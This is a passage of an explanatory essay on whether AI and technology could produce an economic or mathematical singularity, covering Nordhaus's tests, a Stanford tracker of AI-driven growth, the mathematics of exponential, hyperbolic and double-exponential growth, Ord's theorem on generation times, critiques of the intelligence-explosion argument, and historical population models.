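where h is the constant rate at which information capital improves and a is a number that depends on how much people save. The second term exists because people invest part of the output in more capital, and each unit of capital produces more every year. When h is 10% a year, that term doubles about every seven years. Growth is therefore superexponential, but output is finite on every date and there is no finite-time singularity. Nordhaus has to choose a threshold such as 20% because his curve has no special point.

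Nordhaus ran a simulation with constant labour, 10% annual improvement in capital and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth rose past the top of his chart after about 70 years. Capital ended up with almost all the income, but wages were still rising by 200% a year in year 80, because output grew faster than labour's share of it shrank. The economist Robin Hanson notes in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model does not include Good's machines that design better machines, so evidence against Nordhaus's mechanism is not automatically evidence against Good's.

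Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards fast-improving goods. Using American data on 89 kinds of consumption since 1929, he found that goods with rapidly falling prices had lost a little of their share of spending, which slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1% a year. Even a strong shift towards those goods would not lead to a singularity in his model, so the main tests concern production. The table gives the results of those tests from the 2017 revision. The 2021 article uses the same six tests and reaches the same overall conclusion.

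| What should happen near a singularity | What Nordhaus found for the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour exceeds one | Estimates are close to one and can't be reliably told apart from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Total factor productivity grew fastest in the 1950s and by only 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and nearly 0.5 after 2000 | Positive, about 100 years away |
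| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Its share rose, though that of computers and similar equipment fell in the latest years | Positive, more than 100 years away |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | Industries outside information technology, which would show the benefit of better computers, had no broad acceleration | Negative |

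Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, and economists often use it to stand for technology.

For the two positive results, Nordhaus calculated how long the trends would take to reach singular levels. In his simulation, growth passed 20% when capital received 80% of all income. A share of about 40% that rises by 0.47 percentage points a year would reach 80% in roughly 85 years, around 2100, and he allowed 20 years either way. He assumed a constant rate of increase, but in his model effective capital grows faster as its share increases, so the date is probably too late if the model is right. The 80% threshold also comes from that model, so there is no particular reason to expect a singularity at that level if the model is wrong.

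Nordhaus's version meets most of the criteria, with a measurable quantity, a numerical threshold and official statistics to settle it. It still needs a minimum duration and a named economy, since Ireland's GDP grew by about 25% in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved assets there. The timing is less definite. "The Singularity is not near" gives no probability, and readers in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, interpreted the evidence differently. One thought Nordhaus probably gave a singularity before 2100 no more than a 10% chance. Another agreed that the tests counted against an early singularity but would say only "less than 50%", and complained that the method relied on a short run of data and strong assumptions about how technology would change.

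### The Stanford tracker

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, directed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, turned Nordhaus's idea into a monthly scoreboard. *Tracking the economic singularity* presented it as the Takeoff Tracker, which the lab has since renamed the Transformation Tracker. It rates each of twelve American indicators as strong, mild, neutral or contradictory evidence of explosive growth driven by AI. The June edition had two strong readings, three mild and seven neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". The ratings below are from the update of 1 July 2026, in which real interest rates moved from neutral to mild.

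| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private fixed assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along whole supply chains |
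| Contradictory | None |

The supply-chain measures trace a dollar spent on a product back through every supplier and add up the share that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make the product, and the machines that make it, without paid labour. The lab tracks this share for electronics and for whichever industry has the highest share, and neither is rising.

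To rate an indicator, the lab first fits a straight-line trend to its values up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The fit accounts for deviations from the trend that tend to persist from one period to the next. Before fitting a share s, the lab converts it to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper or lower limit. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% is almost 18 times as large as one from 50% to 51%.

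The lab then generates many artificial histories from the fitted trend, fits a new trend to each, and simulates values for the years after 2019. The lab assumes in these simulations that the trend went flat in 2010, so the simulated values fluctuate around the trend's level in that year. It then compares the real average over the latest year with the simulated ones. A real value at or above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, one between 80% and 95% as mild evidence, and one in the lowest 20% as contradictory evidence.

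If nothing had changed since 2010 and the twelve series were independent, each would have a one-in-five chance of a mild or strong reading, so about 2.4 would get one by luck. In July six did, which would happen by luck only about 2% of the time. But the series overlap. Software appears in two, for instance, and capital's share of income in three. The true probability must therefore be higher, but the published ratings don't give enough information to calculate it.

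The choice of 2010 matters even more. Because the simulations stay flat from that year, a series that continues an old upward trend will eventually get a strong reading. In its notes, the lab describes both of July's strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends, and capital's share was already rising in Nordhaus's data long before modern AI. If the lab had extended the old trends and looked for departures from them, an indicator that stayed on its trend would be neutral. The lab deliberately chose to count a persistent trend as evidence, which is defensible if the question is whether the economy is moving in the direction the theory requires. But a persistent trend is weaker evidence that AI has changed anything. Output and productivity, where a singularity in Nordhaus's sense would have to appear, show no break.

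Each of the tracker's twelve indicators has a clear rule for its rating, so a forecast of next month's ratings could be checked. The tracker as a whole has no such rule, because the lab hasn't specified how many strong readings would make the evidence "decisive" or which indicators would have to be among them. The description of the event has also become less precise. The June edition described growth driven by capital, with human labour becoming an ever smaller part of production. The July edition describes a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution in "a vastly shorter time". It gives no growth rate or number of years, so even someone who knew everything that would happen could not say whether the transformation had occurred.

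The lab kept three of Nordhaus's six indicators. It left out the elasticity of substitution because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret, although Nordhaus considered it the key question. It also left out unmeasured productivity growth because the official accounts, by definition, do not include it. The lab hopes to add that indicator later, using its own measure of the benefits people get from goods such as free digital services.

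The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output for a different reason. Economists can't say in advance which way it should move. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise at an accelerating pace. The lab agrees that it might rise at first, if some kinds of capital multiply before automation raises output much. Later, though, each unit of capital would probably produce more and more, and the ratio would fall. Nordhaus's own equations allow either result, depending on how statisticians measure computers. The ratio rises towards a ceiling if they count a computer of twice the quality as twice the capital, but eventually falls if they leave out the improvement in quality. The lab was right to remove the indicator, because one that may move either way can't be evidence against the forecast. Nordhaus's negative result on this test therefore deserves less weight than his result on productivity.

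### Early warning or late confirmation

In the published article, Nordhaus wrote that his tests could give "early warning signs" of a singularity. In his model they would, because capital's share climbs for decades before growth passes 20%, which would give governments time to prepare. But the long warning comes from the model's steady 10% improvement in technology. If a machine began to improve itself rapidly, as Good imagined, capital's share and productivity might look ordinary until shortly before the change. Both a believer and a sceptic would then expect normal readings, so those readings could not be used to tell which of them was right.

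The Stanford lab claims only that the effects should "ultimately become visible" in direct measures of economic impact, which it chose over more speculative leading indicators. Averaging over a year adds little delay when the change is large. If annual growth jumped from 2% to 20%, the one-year average would reach 5% after two months, although publishing the statistics would take longer. Most of the delay would come earlier, between the invention of a capable machine and its widespread use in factories, offices and laboratories.

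Interest rates, unlike the tracker's other measures, can rise before output grows. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders can demand a higher return. Their move in rating from neutral to mild in July is therefore the closest thing the tracker has to an early sign. Heavy government borrowing can also raise interest rates, though, and the lab describes current rates as elevated but not clearly outside the historical range.

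Narrower data may show a change sooner than national totals do. A Federal Reserve note (2026) found limited signs of broad transformation in American output and employment in July, with real effects concentrated in certain parts of the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) includes payroll data on 25,000 firms since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. This age group makes up only 7.4% of workers in the sample, and across all ages, employment is still growing even in the most exposed occupations.

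Vinge listed the automation of "higher and higher level jobs" among the symptoms of an approaching singularity, and job losses among young software developers could be an early case of it. Economists do not yet agree on what caused those losses. The lab cites a study in which remote work accounts for a similar fall in junior hiring, and a Danish study in which employment changes at firms were unrelated to whether they encouraged staff to use AI.

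## Why exponential growth never reaches a singularity

An exponential, like Nordhaus's growth curve, never reaches infinity at a finite time, however fast it rises. Only some curves that grow faster than an exponential do. When machines improve machines, whether progress follows such a curve depends largely on how long each round of improvement takes.

### The exponential and its knee

Let A be some measure of technology or machine ability, and suppose that it grows in proportion to its own size:

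dA/dt = kA.

The left-hand side is the amount A gains per unit of time, and k is the growth rate. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional gain, which is k in every year. Adding up these gains shows that the natural logarithm of A rises by k each year, so

A(t) = A₀ × e^(kt),

where A₀ is the starting size and e is about 2.718. If A starts at 1 and k is 0.07 a year, A is about 2 after 10 years, 33 after 50 and 1,097 after 100. It passes a million after 197 years and a trillion after 395. For every date, the formula gives an ordinary finite number. The time needed to reach a level is the logarithm of that level divided by k, which has no upper limit, so A never runs through all the numbers by any fixed date.

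An exponential also looks the same from every point on it. Someone in year 100 who takes the current level as 1 will see A reach 2 about ten years later, just as someone in year 0 did. Kevin Kenny, a commenter on the Princeton CITP post, adds that people mostly notice proportional change. Replacing a clerk who makes one ledger entry a minute with a machine that makes a hundred a second is an enormous change, but adding a hundred operations a second to a computer that already performs billions makes no noticeable difference.

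The "knee" of an exponential therefore depends on where the chart ends. If the last value sits at the top of the chart, the curve with k = 0.07 reaches a tenth of the chart's height 33 years before the chart's last year, whatever that year is. On a chart that ends in 2000, growth seems to take off in the late 1960s. If the chart runs to 2100 instead, the same curve seems to take off in the late 2060s, and the 1960s look flat.

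### From exponential to hyperbolic growth

Now suppose that A grows in proportion to its square:

dA/dt = kA².

The growth rate is now kA, so it rises as A does. Kendiukhov offers a reason the square might appear. In his model, the speed of progress depends on the current level of the machines and the intelligence of the engineers. While the engineers are human, their intelligence is constant and growth is exponential. Once machines do the engineering, A counts twice, as both the level of the machines and the intelligence of the engineers.

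Dividing both sides by A² and adding up the changes shows that 1/A falls by k each year, so

A(t) = 1/(1/A₀ − kt).

With the same starting values, 1/A begins at 1 and falls by 0.07 a year. After 10 years it is 0.3, so A is 3.3. After 1/0.07 years, or about 14.3, it reaches zero and A goes to infinity, while the exponential has only reached 2.7.

| Level of A | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
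| 2 | 9.9 years | 7.1 years |
| 4 | 19.8 years | 10.7 years |
| 8 | 29.7 years | 12.5 years |
| 1,000 | 98.7 years | 5 days before the singularity |
| 1,000,000 | 197 years | 7.5 minutes before the singularity |
| Infinity | Never | 14.3 years |

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) solved the equation for exponents above 1 other than 2 and found that they also produce a singularity, which comes later as the exponent gets closer to 1. With k = 0.07 and A starting at 1, the singularity comes after 29 years if the exponent is 1.5, after 143 years if it is 1.1, and after 1,429 years if it is 1.01. If the exponent is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. With an exponent of one half, A eventually grows as the square of time.

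Felten wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. Equations like these provide a mathematical basis, but they are relevant only if something keeps the exponent above 1.

### Superexponential growth without a singularity

In the equations above, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this is a result of using powers of A. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, starts from the general rule

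dA/dt = f(A),

where f can be any function that stays positive. At a level where A gains f(A) units a year, one more unit takes about 1/f(A) years. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

T = ∫ dA/f(A).

A goes to infinity at time T if the integral is finite, and otherwise stays finite on every date. For kA, each doubling takes the same 9.9 years, so A never becomes infinite. For kA², successive doublings take 7.1, 3.6, 1.8 years and so on, and A becomes infinite after their total of 14.3 years.

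Between these two cases lies

dA/dt = kA log A.

The growth rate is now k log A, which rises without limit, so this is superexponential growth. But each doubling adds only a fixed amount to log A, so the time per doubling shrinks roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of those fractions grows without limit, which means the curve never reaches a singularity.

A still grows extremely fast. Its logarithm grows exponentially, so A is a double exponential, the exponential of an exponential. If A starts at 2.72, where its growth rate is again 7%, it grows 5.6-fold in the first 14.3 years and about 90-trillion-fold in 50 years. The ordinary exponential grows 33-fold in the same 50 years.

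Ord later discovered that Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of the singularity, had preferred this form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. Sandberg quotes Kurzweil's reasoning, which uses a network such as the internet as an example. If the number of users doubles, twice as many people benefit, but the value to each person rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. Multiplying the two gives n log n. The resulting equation has no singularity, and Kurzweil tentatively ruled out anything faster because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

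His reason for rejecting the faster equations is weak, because a double exponential also passes any limit that a finite world could set, and within decades in the example above. If the world's finite size rules out the hyperbola as a complete description, it rules out the double exponential too.

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil reached a double exponential in another way. He assumed that knowledge and the speed of technology increased each other, which alone would give an ordinary exponential, and that the resources devoted to computing grew exponentially by themselves. Sandberg asks why those resources wouldn't also grow faster as knowledge increased, and argues that any such feedback would bring back a finite-time singularity. The objection is fair, but some feedback would not produce a singularity. If resources rose only with the logarithm of knowledge, A, then knowledge would grow at a rate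 proportional to A log A and would not become infinite in finite time.

In these equations, only a narrow range of functions lies between exponential growth and a singularity. Ord notes that A(log A)² is enough for a singularity, while a modest increase in the difficulty of research could slow growth to exponential or below. Still, a rising growth rate alone does not show that a curve is hyperbolic. In one of Ord's examples, a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, growth is superexponential, but A is finite on every date.

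### Why the length of each round matters

In these equations, feedback is continuous, so any gain, however small, immediately speeds up the next one. But in a laboratory, researchers or machines have to design a new system, train it and test it before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of one such round the "generation time".

Suppose each round takes one year and adds A² to A. If A starts at 1, it is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in the years that follow. If the same rule ran continuously, with k = 1, A would become infinite at the end of the first year.

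No growth rule can produce a singularity if the rounds have a fixed length, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. Ord warns against using the doubling time to judge whether growth will reach a singularity. In the fifth year of the example, A doubles almost eleven times, about once every 34 days, and the doubling time continues to fall towards zero. But A stays finite because the generation time, which is the length of a round, is still one year.

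A singularity is possible if the rounds get shorter. Ord illustrates this with a simplified version of a model that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, published in 1985. Engineers had been doubling the speed of computers at regular intervals. If AI programs took over that work, each doubling would make the programs twice as fast, and the next doubling would take half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on:

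2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4.

After four years, the programs have completed infinitely many doublings.

Solomonoff's formal model, which Sandberg describes, also includes spending on machines. The speed of hardware progress depends on the combined size of the human research community and the machines that do similar work. Suppose the price of computing initially halves every four years. If each year's spending at first buys machines equal to the whole human research community, the singularity comes after a little over four and a half years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting the budget by 99% delays the singularity by less than 17 years because most of the growth comes from the feedback between machines and hardware progress.

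Ord turns the point about shrinking rounds into a theorem. A reaches a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
- A eventually passes every level, however high.

The rounds must therefore shrink fast enough that their total time is finite, and shrinking towards zero does not guarantee this. If the nth round takes 2/n² years, the total is about 3.3 years. If it takes 2/n years, the total is infinite. Moravec had likewise found that a quadratic speed-up of successive machines would produce a singularity, but a linear one would not.

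Whether A reaches a singularity depends surprisingly little on the gain in each round. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. These gains are astronomical, but A never reaches a singularity. In another, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Infinitely many rounds take about 101 years in total, and the tiny additions add up to infinity, so A reaches a singularity.

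A process without a mathematical singularity can still be far faster than anything physically possible. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the number of rounds completed by any date is finite, but about 1.5 × 10⁴³ of them fit into the first century.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a related result with a different model, in which the benefits of a small extra improvement return only after a development cycle. Extra spending or computing power can speed up the improvement's growth, but only up to a limit set by the length of the cycle and the strength of the feedback. If each improvement leads to 1.5 others of the same size and a cycle takes six months, the original gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. The equations describe small departures from an existing path, so they don't prove Ord's theorem, but like the theorem, they show that the cycle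 is important.

### A floor on generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and improving the way a model is trained takes months. An AI system might rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. But it would soon run out of improvements to make if the model stayed the same.

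If each round in Solomonoff's example takes at least half a year, computers double in speed 2, 3, 3.5 and 4 years after the start. At year 4, when they would otherwise have become infinitely fast, they are 16 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then grows exponentially, quadrupling every year. If the minimum is one month instead, they are 64 times as fast at year 4 and then become about 4,000 times faster every year. Either minimum removes the singularity, but no industry has ever come close to the growth rate that the one-month minimum allows.

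Ord therefore expects an intelligence explosion, if there is one, to go through several phases. At first, human researchers produce ordinary exponential growth. As machines do more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes superexponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, A approaches some ceiling and growth levels off, as in a logistic curve. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth in the third phase would be linear.

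The ceiling on an intelligence explosion could be well below the best possible intelligence. It might come from the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or from a lack of training data on subjects that people rarely write about. Two explosions that started from different systems could therefore stop at different levels.

A speed-up can also matter a great deal without changing the shape of the curve. If AI made research ten times faster and then stopped speeding it up, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. Ord considers this potentially dangerous, even though growth would not be superexponential after the transition. METR estimated that development at Anthropic was running about twice as fast, which is a smaller speed-up, and the estimate alone doesn't show whether the speed will keep rising.

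### How a model that breaks down can still be useful

Some economists reject any equation with a finite-time singularity. According to a 2007 paper quoted by Sandberg, a description of growing knowledge is plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite in a finite time and did not start from zero at some finite date in the past. For equations of the form dA/dt = kA^r, where A is knowledge, the first requirement rules out values of r above 1 and the second rules out values below 1, which leaves only exponential growth (r = 1).

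Sandberg replies that a simple model of a complicated process doesn't need to hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, which physicists take as signs of where the theories stop applying. He thinks a growth model's plausibility should depend on how well it fits the past and present.

Suppose that a doubling needs at least one three-month round of research. The hyperbola with k = 0.07 must then fail about half a year before its singularity, when the next doubling would have to take three months. At that point A is about 29, whereas an exponential with the same initial growth rate would give 2.6. The hyperbola would be wrong about what happened next, but it would have been right for almost 14 years, and anyone who rejected it because of the infinity would have missed most of the growth in that time.

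But this defence works only if there is independent evidence for the hyperbola, since many curves fit the early years about equally well. A forecaster also needs to know roughly where the model will fail. If each doubling took at least one year, the hyperbola would already fail when A was about 7.

### Whether better machines are better designers

An intelligence explosion requires that more intelligent machines be better at designing machines. The philosopher David Chalmers made this assumption explicit in 2010 with his proportionality thesis. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes the thesis as the claim that any gain in a designer's intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thought denying it was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument for an intelligence explosion.

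The thesis alone doesn't produce a singularity. Suppose that each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. If every round takes a year, intelligence grows exponentially and is 2.9 times its original level after 11 years. But if the first round takes a year and the machines also work faster in proportion to their intelligence, each later round takes 1/1.1 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into 11 years, which produces a singularity.

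Thorstad notes that Chalmers modelled the intelligence explosion as exponential, while most writers have used faster growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months.

Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He argued that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the thesis would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. He also objects that it confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's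 contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him without being able to design a computer, and it is not obvious that the machines he designed could design anything.

Both objections succeed against Chalmers's example. Ord's integral even supports the first, because whether the integral is finite depends on f at every level up to infinity, and no observation at a single level can settle that. For the same reason, weak returns today would not prove that the thesis fails later.

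Thorstad also gives five general reasons to doubt that intelligence could grow so fast for so long:

- An extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the supply of energy, will close off some routes to improvement.
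- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

The bottleneck objection is consistent with Ord's analysis. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process became infinitely fast and the rest could not change, the process would become only ten times faster. If a round of AI development takes a year and a tenth of that time cannot be shortened, the generation time cannot fall below about five weeks. This limit rules out a singularity but still allows about ten rounds a year.

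Thorstad's evidence for slow gains in intelligence is less convincing. He cites a survey in which performance in chess, Go and other tasks rose only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. Ord points out that the usual chess rating scale is logarithmic, so the same linear gains look exponential when measured by the odds of winning.

The objection that ideas get harder to find has a mathematical answer, which Ord sets out without discussing Thorstad. It begins with a standard equation for research by the economist Charles Jones:

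dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is positive because ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers is constant, progress is slower than exponential because the exponent of A is below 1.

The result can change when the researchers are AI programs and A is the efficiency with which they use computers. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many researchers, so L is proportional to A and the exponent of A becomes 1 + λ − β. Ideas still get harder to find, but growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β. For example, if λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.3 and growth is hyperbolic, but raising β to 0.9 lowers the exponent to 0.8, and A's growth rate then falls over time.

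This shows that growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, since the number of researchers may rise fast enough to compensate. Thorstad is right that a small loss of productivity becomes large over many rounds, but the equation already accounts for this. The equation is less useful against his other objections, because it assumes that AI programs can do all the research and that β never rises. Ord adds that it strictly models an efficiency explosion, in which the programs become cheaper to run and more numerous but don't have to become more intelligent.

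Thorstad demands extraordinary evidence for the claim that growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The claim that AI could compress ten years of progress into one requires much less growth, so it needs correspondingly less evidence.

### Estimates of the feedback in 2026

Ord's source for the efficiency model is *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. They model a network of technologies that improve one another, together with economic feedback. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Halperin, build on that work in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and try to estimate whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself.

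Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their technical argument because people use it to mean different things. They ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which the growth rate of AI would keep rising even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed constant. They express the answer as an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1%. In their basic model, better algorithms directly make the next discovery easier or harder, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps with the research.

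An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose algorithms improve by 1%, which directly raises the speed of further improvement by 0.4%. The better algorithms also make AI 0.8% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises research speed by 0.5%, which adds another 0.4%. The speed of improvement therefore rises by 0.8%, less than the 1% improvement in the algorithms, so the growth rate falls. If AI became twice as useful in research, the second effect would be 0.8% and the total 1.2%, so the growth rate would rise.

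The total works like the exponent in the earlier equations. Growth slows if the total is below 1, is exponential if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that the direct effect alone is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady growth has required more and more research.

AI algorithms have improved quickly nonetheless. By one measure, the training time needed to match the performance of the 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But companies also greatly increased their research effort in those years, so the rapid improvement doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself.

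The authors estimate its strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. Over ten points, gains of 9% would compound to make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at 15%.

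These figures suggest that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but they don't support much confidence about the future because the authors also find ample evidence that the effect is increasing. Two of them, writing for METR (2026) in July, described the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate also depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity and on an index whose points may not represent equal steps in research ability.

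Even an estimate above 15% would not show that a singularity was coming. The total could fall below 1 again if companies ran short of data, computing power or human judgement. Ord's theorem would rule out a singularity for as long as each round took a fixed time. Ord regards an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it.

Burtsev warns against using the speed of progress as a substitute for such estimates. Large budgets can produce rapid progress when feedback is weak, and strong feedback may at first be too slow to notice. Whether feedback sustains itself may also differ between one company and the whole industry. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 improvements of the same size at that laboratory and, through published papers and shared tools, another 0.6 at its rival. Neither laboratory's own feedback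 would sustain itself, but the industry's would, because each improvement would lead to 1.2 others in total.

The companies hold much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If those times stopped falling while capabilities continued to rise, that would be evidence of a lower limit on generation time.

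## Whether human production has grown exponentially

Researchers fitted hyperbolas to human population decades before anyone tried to estimate the feedback in AI research. Others have since described the historical record as a series of exponentials, a single modern exponential or a straight line. These descriptions partly concern different quantities. World output is the number of people multiplied by output per person, and for most of history only the number of people changed much. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while growth in world output has sped up greatly over the last 10,000. Steady growth in income per person in those economies therefore does not by itself refute a hyperbola for world output.

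### The 1960 population formula

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population over roughly the last two thousand years, leaving out any that seemed merely to copy another. The curve that fitted best was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical error was about 7%. Because the exponent is almost exactly 1, the population doubles each time half of the remaining years have passed. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, which in 2026 was a Friday. The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years, so the choice of a particular day was a joke.

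Von Foerster and his colleagues based the formula on the idea that a larger human population might grow faster, because people can communicate and cooperate to overcome natural limits. Animals in a crowded space compete for food, so their growth slows and follows a logistic curve. The researchers made their forecast conditional on human growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. They hoped it would not, and proposed reducing the average family to a little over two children.

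The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people. The last figure is a projection.

| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Mid-1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Mid-1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Mid-2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Mid-2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| Mid-2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* notes that population was still ahead in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online demonstration of the formula, dates population's departure from the curve to around 2000.

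The growth rate had fallen below the formula's much earlier, in the 1970s. The formula's rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years remaining, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 1.9% in 1975 and 2.7% in 1990. The real rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and is now under 1%. Population stayed above the formula's total for another two decades only because it was already ahead, so the totals alone would have made the formula look accurate long after growth had begun to slow.

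Population growth slowed because people had fewer children as they became richer. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two today. Fewer children died, schooling and contraception spread, and parents spent more on each child. The formula assumed that population would grow faster as human abilities increased, which stopped being true.

Sandberg describes a possible defence by Francis Heylighen, a theorist of complex systems. If parents have fewer children but educate them better, each person may contribute more to technology, so it could keep accelerating without rapid population growth. This is possible, but the population data can't be evidence for it, since the population that was supposed to drive the acceleration is no longer growing as it did.

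The date was also less certain than the good fit suggested. *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers change the formula's settings, and a singularity around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) even fits a hyperbola to population up to 2020. It adds that the model no longer reaches infinity if the population grows in fixed time steps, which Ord's analysis also implies.

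### Kremer's mechanism

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave an economic reason for hyperbolic growth. He assumed that every person has about the same chance of inventing something and that new inventions build on old ones. Technology A then grows at a rate proportional to the population L:

dA/dt = B × L × A,

where B is a constant. His other assumption came from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until people have only enough to live on. Better technology therefore leads to more people instead of richer ones.

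Since the amount of land is limited, each extra farmer adds less food than the one before. In Sandberg's version of the model, the number of people that technology can support is proportional to

A^((1−α)/α),

where α measures how quickly output per person falls as the land fills up. If α is one third, the exponent is 2, so technology that is 10% better supports 21% more people. Population then grows at twice the rate of technology. Technology's growth rate is proportional to population, so population's growth rate is too, which produces a hyperbola.

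Kremer tested the model in two ways. He first compared growth rates with population sizes from one million BC onwards and found that larger populations had generally grown faster. The same pattern would appear if growth had simply been slow before the Industrial Revolution and fast after it.

The other test used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off several regions from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By Kremer's figures, population density in 1500 was almost five people per square kilometre across Europe, Asia and Africa, about 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia. Tasmania had simpler technology than the Australian mainland, and the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out.

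Kremer's model predicts this ranking, and the ranking doesn't depend on fitting a curve to uncertain dates. But there are only five regions, and they differ in more than size. Much of Australia is desert, and Eurasia had more plants and animals that people could domesticate. The test supports the idea that isolation and small populations hold back technology, but it can't show that growth rates rose in exact proportion to population.

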